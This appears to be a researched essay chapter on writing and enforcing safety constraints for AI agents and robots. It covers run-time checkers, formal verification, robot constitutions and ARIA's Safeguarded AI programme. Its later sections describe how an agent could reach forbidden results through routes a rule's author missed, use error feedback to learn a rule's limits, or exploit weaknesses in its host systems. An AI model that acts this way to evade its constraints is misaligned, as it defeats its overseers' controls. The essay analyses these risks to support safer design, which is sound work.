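Companies complain about the cost of compliance. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a technology trade association, estimates that ending double assessment under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The consumer organisation BEUC replied that the amendments create "dangerous loopholes", as IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports. Both were arguing about duplicated or relocated rules, and the amendments kept the Machinery Regulation's own outside assessment.

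A more serious objection is that proof can take so long that people get hurt waiting for a safer machine. Suppose a conventional machine injures someone every 100,000 hours, and a learned successor would do so every million. If the certifier first demands 3 million failure-free hours, conventional machines cause about 30 injuries over the same number of working hours, while the new ones would have caused three. The German findings on bypassed guards strengthen this objection, as they did the case for muting.

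But the calculation assumes we already know the successor's injury rate, which the test is meant to measure. If the learned machine injured someone every 10,000 hours, using it for those 3 million hours would cause 300 injuries. Success in simulation is weak evidence of the real injury rate, and a company that has spent years on a product is poorly placed to judge it.

A warehouse could also collect evidence without depending on the detector. It could leave the forklift's own scanner active and log every time the cameras would have muted it. Staff could then check whether anyone was in the trailer. The forklift would stay slow during the test, which would limit output. The objection also doesn't apply to most of the learned controllers in factories today. The ones at Yokkaichi, in the Trane buildings and at Big West went into service without anyone certifying the learned part, because it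 performed no safety function.

A regulator could use staged approval for machines like Digit 5, whose benefit comes from removing the barrier. Showing that a new machine injures someone no more than once every 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours, a tenth of the time needed to show a rate of once every million hours. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would accumulate those hours in five months, at sites that keep some conventional protection, such as low speed near people. Approval for a larger fleet could then depend on their record. The Commission can also move learned safety components to the easier category as standards and test methods improve.

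Staged approval would require manufacturers to report encounters, missed detections and software versions in a common format, even when nobody is hurt. The monitoring and incident rules due by August 2028 could provide some of this data. If they cover only serious incidents, regulators will learn how many people were hurt but not how many times the detector failed, so they will not find out whether a network has a blind spot until it leads to injuries.

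## Writing constraints for general AI agents

Each learned controller in a factory or warehouse does one job, whereas a general AI agent can attempt almost any office task. The agent is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and similar models now direct robots. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as "send this email" or "update customer 4172". Its developers would like to limit these calls with rules that a computer can check.

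Five conditions made safety constraints easier to write and enforce in industry. The plant had a small set of measurable variables, and its task changed little from month to month. Engineers knew a safe state for the equipment, had a fallback controller ready, and could add a layer of protection independent of the learned controller. Few general agents work under all five conditions.

### Rules enforced while the agent runs

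The most direct approach puts a check between the agent and its tools. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such checks. Their first example is an assistant that can send money from its user's account. The rule has three parts:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Condition: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Response: the software pauses and asks the user to approve or cancel.

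Other rules stop the agent, replace its action with a fixed one, or send the model a message naming the rule it broke so that it can choose again. The transfer rule is an action constraint, so it needs no prediction, but someone has to keep the list of family members correct.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules by giving a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions asked for, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". In one category, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

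Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks they tested, so the test provides little evidence of how well the rules handle unfamiliar risks. It also provides no evidence about the rule against deleting sensitive files, because the agent refused all 30 instructions to delete them and never triggered the rule. In a separate test on household tasks, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that caught 71% of the hazards.

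With hand-written rules, the household agent carried out none of its dangerous tasks. Without them, it carried out 79% of those in the worst category. One rule stopped it from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. With the rules, the agent also completed slightly fewer safe tasks, 54.3% instead of 58.6%.

False alarms may matter more in daily use. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky. Suppose that in an ordinary office one program in 1,000 is dangerous, and a rule flags 90% of the dangerous programs and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 programs, it would flag 90 dangerous and 4,995 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the requests for approval would then involve a real danger, and staff may well start approving them without reading them.

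Newer systems make the checks more rigorous. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and tests it with five fairly small models on simulated customer-service tasks. Agents without the guard made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with it made none. The zero is guaranteed by the design, because the same policy determines which calls are blocked and which are counted as violations. The effect on task success is more informative. Success did not change significantly when error messages identified the rule the agent had broken, and for four of the five models this feedback worked better than a bare refusal.

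*NOMOS* (2026) automatically turns a company's written policies into checks. The checks use only facts from tool results and the user's messages, not the model's own claims. If a refund requires the customer's consent, the agent cannot satisfy the check by stating that the customer agreed. An interlock with its own sensor likewise does not rely on the controller's own output to determine whether a condition is met.

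*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small tests on a call's details and the current database can even raise task success, because they prevent silent errors that would make the task impossible to complete. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), however, checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative.

Of the five industrial conditions, the independent layer carries over best to general AI agents because the check runs outside the model. The stable-task condition does not carry over, and the fallback for these agents is usually a person. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring is the only formal approach with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from run-time monitoring cover one step or a short sequence of steps.

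### An office agent that must never delete customer data

Suppose a company tells the agent that manages its sales records never to delete customer data. A new employee would understand the instruction well enough, but a computer cannot check whether the agent follows it until somebody defines what counts as deletion.

An agent can delete data by removing a record, but also by replacing a phone number with a blank, merging the records of two customers who share a name, or moving a folder to a place that the system empties after 30 days. The company has to decide whether removing duplicates and outdated addresses also counts as deletion. European customers can often demand that a company erase their data, so an absolute ban on deletion would sometimes conflict with the law. The company would then have to revise the ban, as the Trane team revised its limits.

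Some of the agent's tool calls are much easier to check than others:

| Tool call | What software can check first | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a record | The type of record | Nothing, if the ban is absolute |
| Change a field | Whether the new value is blank | Whether anyone still needs the old value |
| Merge two records | Whether the names and emails match | Whether they belong to one person |
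| Change how long the system keeps records | Whether the new period is shorter | Which records the next clean-up will remove |
| Run a script | The text of the script | Everything the script will do |
| Email a supplier | The words of the message | What the supplier will do |

The fourth row resembles a slow chemical process. If the agent shortens the retention period from seven years to two, the call itself deletes nothing, but that night an ordinary clean-up program removes five years of records without further action by the agent.

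*Tether* (2026) illustrates why scripts are hard to constrain. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, a rule can track exactly which files are unaltered copies of confidential ones and forbid the agent to upload them. If the agent uses a general command line, the monitor receives each action as a string of text, and the rule can only approximate this restriction. Replacing the command line with a few specific tools therefore makes the limits more exact but the agent less versatile.

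Checking tool calls one at a time may not be enough. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concerns harm from sequences in which each call looks ordinary. For example, an agent might export the customer list, import it into a new system that has no field for notes, and archive the old system. No single call deletes the notes, but they are gone once the archive expires.

The company can avoid many of these predictions by changing what the agent can do. It can deny the agent's database account permission to delete records, keep every earlier version of a record, and store backups under an account the agent cannot use. The database then blocks direct deletions regardless of the model's output, and staff can reverse a bad update. Like the interlocks at Yokkaichi, these measures also protect against people's mistakes.

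A daily count of customer records would add a check like the mass balance that could have revealed the rising liquid at Texas City. If the company had 10,000 customers yesterday, added 40 and approved 3 erasures, it should have 10,037 today. A count of 9,900 would mean something is wrong. The count would still be correct if every phone number were blank, so the software should also compare a sample of records with the backup.

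An agent stopped partway through a task can leave damage behind even if it has deleted nothing. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system and a monitor stops it after 4,000. Those 4,000 records now exist in both systems. If some staff correct addresses in the old system and others in the new one, nobody knows which address is right.

A database can undo all the changes in a transaction that does not finish, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has already read. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists irreversible effects among the complications that did not arise in the classical theory of program monitoring. Another is that checking a constraint may rely on a fallible judgement, such as whether two records describe the same person.

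*Soteria* (2026) verifies a plan in advance so that the agent can recover by returning to it when the monitor blocks a call. This is weaker than a fallback controller because the agent still has to carry out the plan. In the sales office, the safe state could be read-only access, with staff finishing the move by hand. They would need a list of what the agent has already done.

### Safety rules in ordinary language

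Nobody can list every dangerous combination of objects in a kitchen the way a company can list an office agent's tools, so Google DeepMind has tried writing safety rules in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a set of such rules a constitution and places it at the start of the model's instructions. A hypothetical rule such as "keep hot things out of children's reach" would cover soup, irons and candles without naming them.

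The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise unsafe situations and actions, and some of its scenarios come from real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which used the benchmark on Google's robot models, describes the score as the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgements of safety. In the paper that introduced ASIMOV, software raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6% by automatically amending its rules.

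The model's answers match people's on 80.6% of questions, so they differ on about one in five. Even the lowest safety integrity level in industry allows at most one failure in ten demands. The comparison is rough, because a benchmark may contain unusually hard cases and some of the disagreements are probably excessive caution. On the other hand, a robot that correctly answers that a pan is hot may still misjudge where the handle is.

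*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (October 2025) describes a second version of the benchmark, which adds questions about how severe an injury could be and what an action would lead to. Newer models may well score higher than the early results, but a higher score would still measure average agreement with people and would not show that a limit holds at every step.

The robots' language model is meant to reason about safety before acting, and it can trigger lower-level systems such as collision avoidance. Those systems have the advantages of an industrial limit because they work with distances and speeds that sensors can measure. They can keep the arm from hitting a child, but they can't detect whether the cup it puts down contains bleach.

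No independent layer checks that judgement if the same model plans the action and interprets the rules, so one misunderstanding can affect both. Attackers can also manipulate the instructions, and researchers have already demonstrated such attacks on commercial robots, according to the paper on constitutions. A known safe state is also harder to find than in a warehouse. An arm on a fixed base can stop safely when it is empty, but not while it holds a pan of boiling water over the edge of a table.

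### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a powerful AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which would be much stronger evidence than a test score. Three components produce this guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

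For the tank with the 4 m limit, the world model is the equation for the level, and the specification is that the level must be at most 4 m. The verifier checks that a proposed series of inflows never raises the calculated level above 4 m. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to cars, data centres, medical advice and household robots.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the possible versions of each component in its framework. Specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which completely encodes everything people might want. Rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets, such as a robot constitution, are at level 2. Hand-written formal limits on a few tractable properties are at level 3. World models range from opaque learned simulators to models that experts have audited or that provably follow from the laws of physics.

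A footnote in the paper shows how an imperfect world model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.001, the guarantee is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. An agent that makes thousands of tool calls therefore needs an extremely reliable model or a new verification every few steps.

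Dalrymple and colleagues' design includes several of the industrial conditions. Their example of a self-driving car has monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and backup systems that take over if they don't. The variables are harder to define. Their example specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is the same kind of phrase as "never delete customer data". They acknowledge that harm is vague and difficult to formalise.

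### The dispute over specifications and world models

Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification and the world model for the cases that matter most. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses the idea of machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. He says that predicting what an arbitrary sequence would do inside a person would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

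Hatfield-Dodds repeated the criticism in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calling the proposal "vaporware". Hatfield-Dodds wrote that the proposal's supporters point to simple, closed systems to show that guarantees are feasible, and to general AI to show that they are important. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a specification that prohibits an AI from exploiting human psychology.

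Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough if the limit is 60. The lower limit for the tank with the partly blocked outlet relied on the same idea.

For DNA, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein made by a virus could let it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect people, and nobody has to simulate a whole body. The test would also forbid some useful gene therapies. In the comments, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes a simpler rule that the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This constrains the machine's actions instead of requiring a prediction about human bodies, but the machine must refuse every new sequence until the board has considered it.

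These replies are convincing where a cautious model still allows useful work. In the sales office, "any script might delete anything" is a true and cautious model, but it would block every script. The disagreement is mostly about how often someone can find a model that is both true and narrow enough. Ammann concedes part of the point and considers the approach unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open. Power grids and supply chains are better candidates. By that standard, it is reasonable to seek guarantees for the office agent's database but not for its emails.

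Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system is powerful enough to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not show that the kind of model a verifier needs is possible. A dangerous system needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might propose, in a form that people can audit. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that theirs at least makes them explicit.

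Models learned from data could reduce the work of writing constraints. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that software can analyse formally, and that the agents correct these models as they gain experience. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, warns that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. BCOOLER's early networks, for example, predicted the plant's behaviour well while ignoring the controller's actions.

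Ammann also describes an option that requires proving less, in which the verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. This suits a tank because the backup can close the inlet. It would help the office agent with database changes that staff can reverse, but not with emails, since no backup can undo an email's effect on the person who reads it.

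Writing the specification remains difficult even if software generates the formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that software for translating ordinary language into formal rules usually produces valid formulas, but they often have the wrong meaning. For example, a translation of "never delete customer data" might prohibit only the delete command. The verifier could then prove that the agent complies even if it overwrites every customer's phone number.

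### Where ARIA's programme stands

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Dalrymple started the programme to show that AI could run critical systems behind a "gatekeeper" that would let through only outputs with a proof of safety, but the programme's plans have since changed considerably.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to a new machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's mid-2026 overview, says that ARIA had planned the round on the assumption that risky, general-purpose AI might not become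 openly available, and that this assumption had proved false.

Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, offers to fund three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. After six weeks of work, a separate team will attack each system. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. The best-known example, the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 1.4 lines per person per working day. The call cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks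 in one proof language and 27% in another, and the models have improved since.

Software is a good subject because its possible behaviours are easier to define than those of a kitchen or a human body. ARIA still warns that a specification "may be incomplete" and that the people who write it may overlook real forms of attack, so it is funding an attacking team. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

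Ammann writes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit. On this point, the revised plan comes close to the critics' view. Getting the specs and assumptions right is slow. One supply-chain project began by interviewing more than 80 people in the medicines trade, and the Trane team similarly had to question building managers about their limits.

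In mid-November 2026, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA still planned to name the winning cybersecurity teams in the coming months. The programme ends in late 2027. If the teams succeed, their proofs will cover the software around AI agents, such as a firewall, but not the agents' decisions. Such proofs could still help the sales office, whose protection depends on the database rejecting every forbidden call.

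### Limits that an agent can reason about

The learned controller at Yokkaichi does not reason about why a limit exists or about other ways to get the same result. BCOOLER searched for savings up to its limits, but only among combinations of settings that engineers had defined.

A capable agent can write programs, combine tools and ask people for help, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance. It may also read a rule that constrains it, or work out what the rule forbids from the calls that fail. A good assistant finds another way to finish the job when a colleague is away or a file is missing. If an agent treats a blocked call the same way, it may reach the forbidden result through an action that the rule's author never considered, even if it has no hostile aim.

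Feedback therefore has a drawback, because the message that helped most models in the tests by Sankar and colleagues also gives a more capable agent better information about the rule's limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. A rule may match the intended limit well in ordinary use but fail when a strong planner searches for the best result the rule allows. They conclude that a system with stronger planning abilities may need a more accurate specification.

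A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones when something unexpected happens, because it blocks any action its author did not think of. However, a permitted tool can still have unforeseen effects, and each action left off the list makes the agent less useful. Permissions that the agent cannot change are more robust than instructions it has to interpret. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that agents might try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on, and recommends formal proofs for those systems. It predicts that such proofs will secure many vulnerable components but will not remove every risk.

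Ammann's reply to critics includes a stricter measure for an untrusted AI. The AI must prove that its answer meets the specification and that no other answer does. It can then only give that answer or decline, so it has almost no opportunity to influence the world through its choice. This could work for a delivery schedule with a single cheapest solution, but not for a letter to a customer, which the agent could write acceptably in many ways.

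A company also has to repeat its tests whenever it replaces the model behind an agent, even if the tools and the rules stay the same. A warehouse robot's stopping distance stays valid when engineers retrain its traffic software, but whether a rule about customer data works depends on the model. The old model may have complied for a year only because it never happened to use a gap in the rule, and its replacement could do so in its first week.
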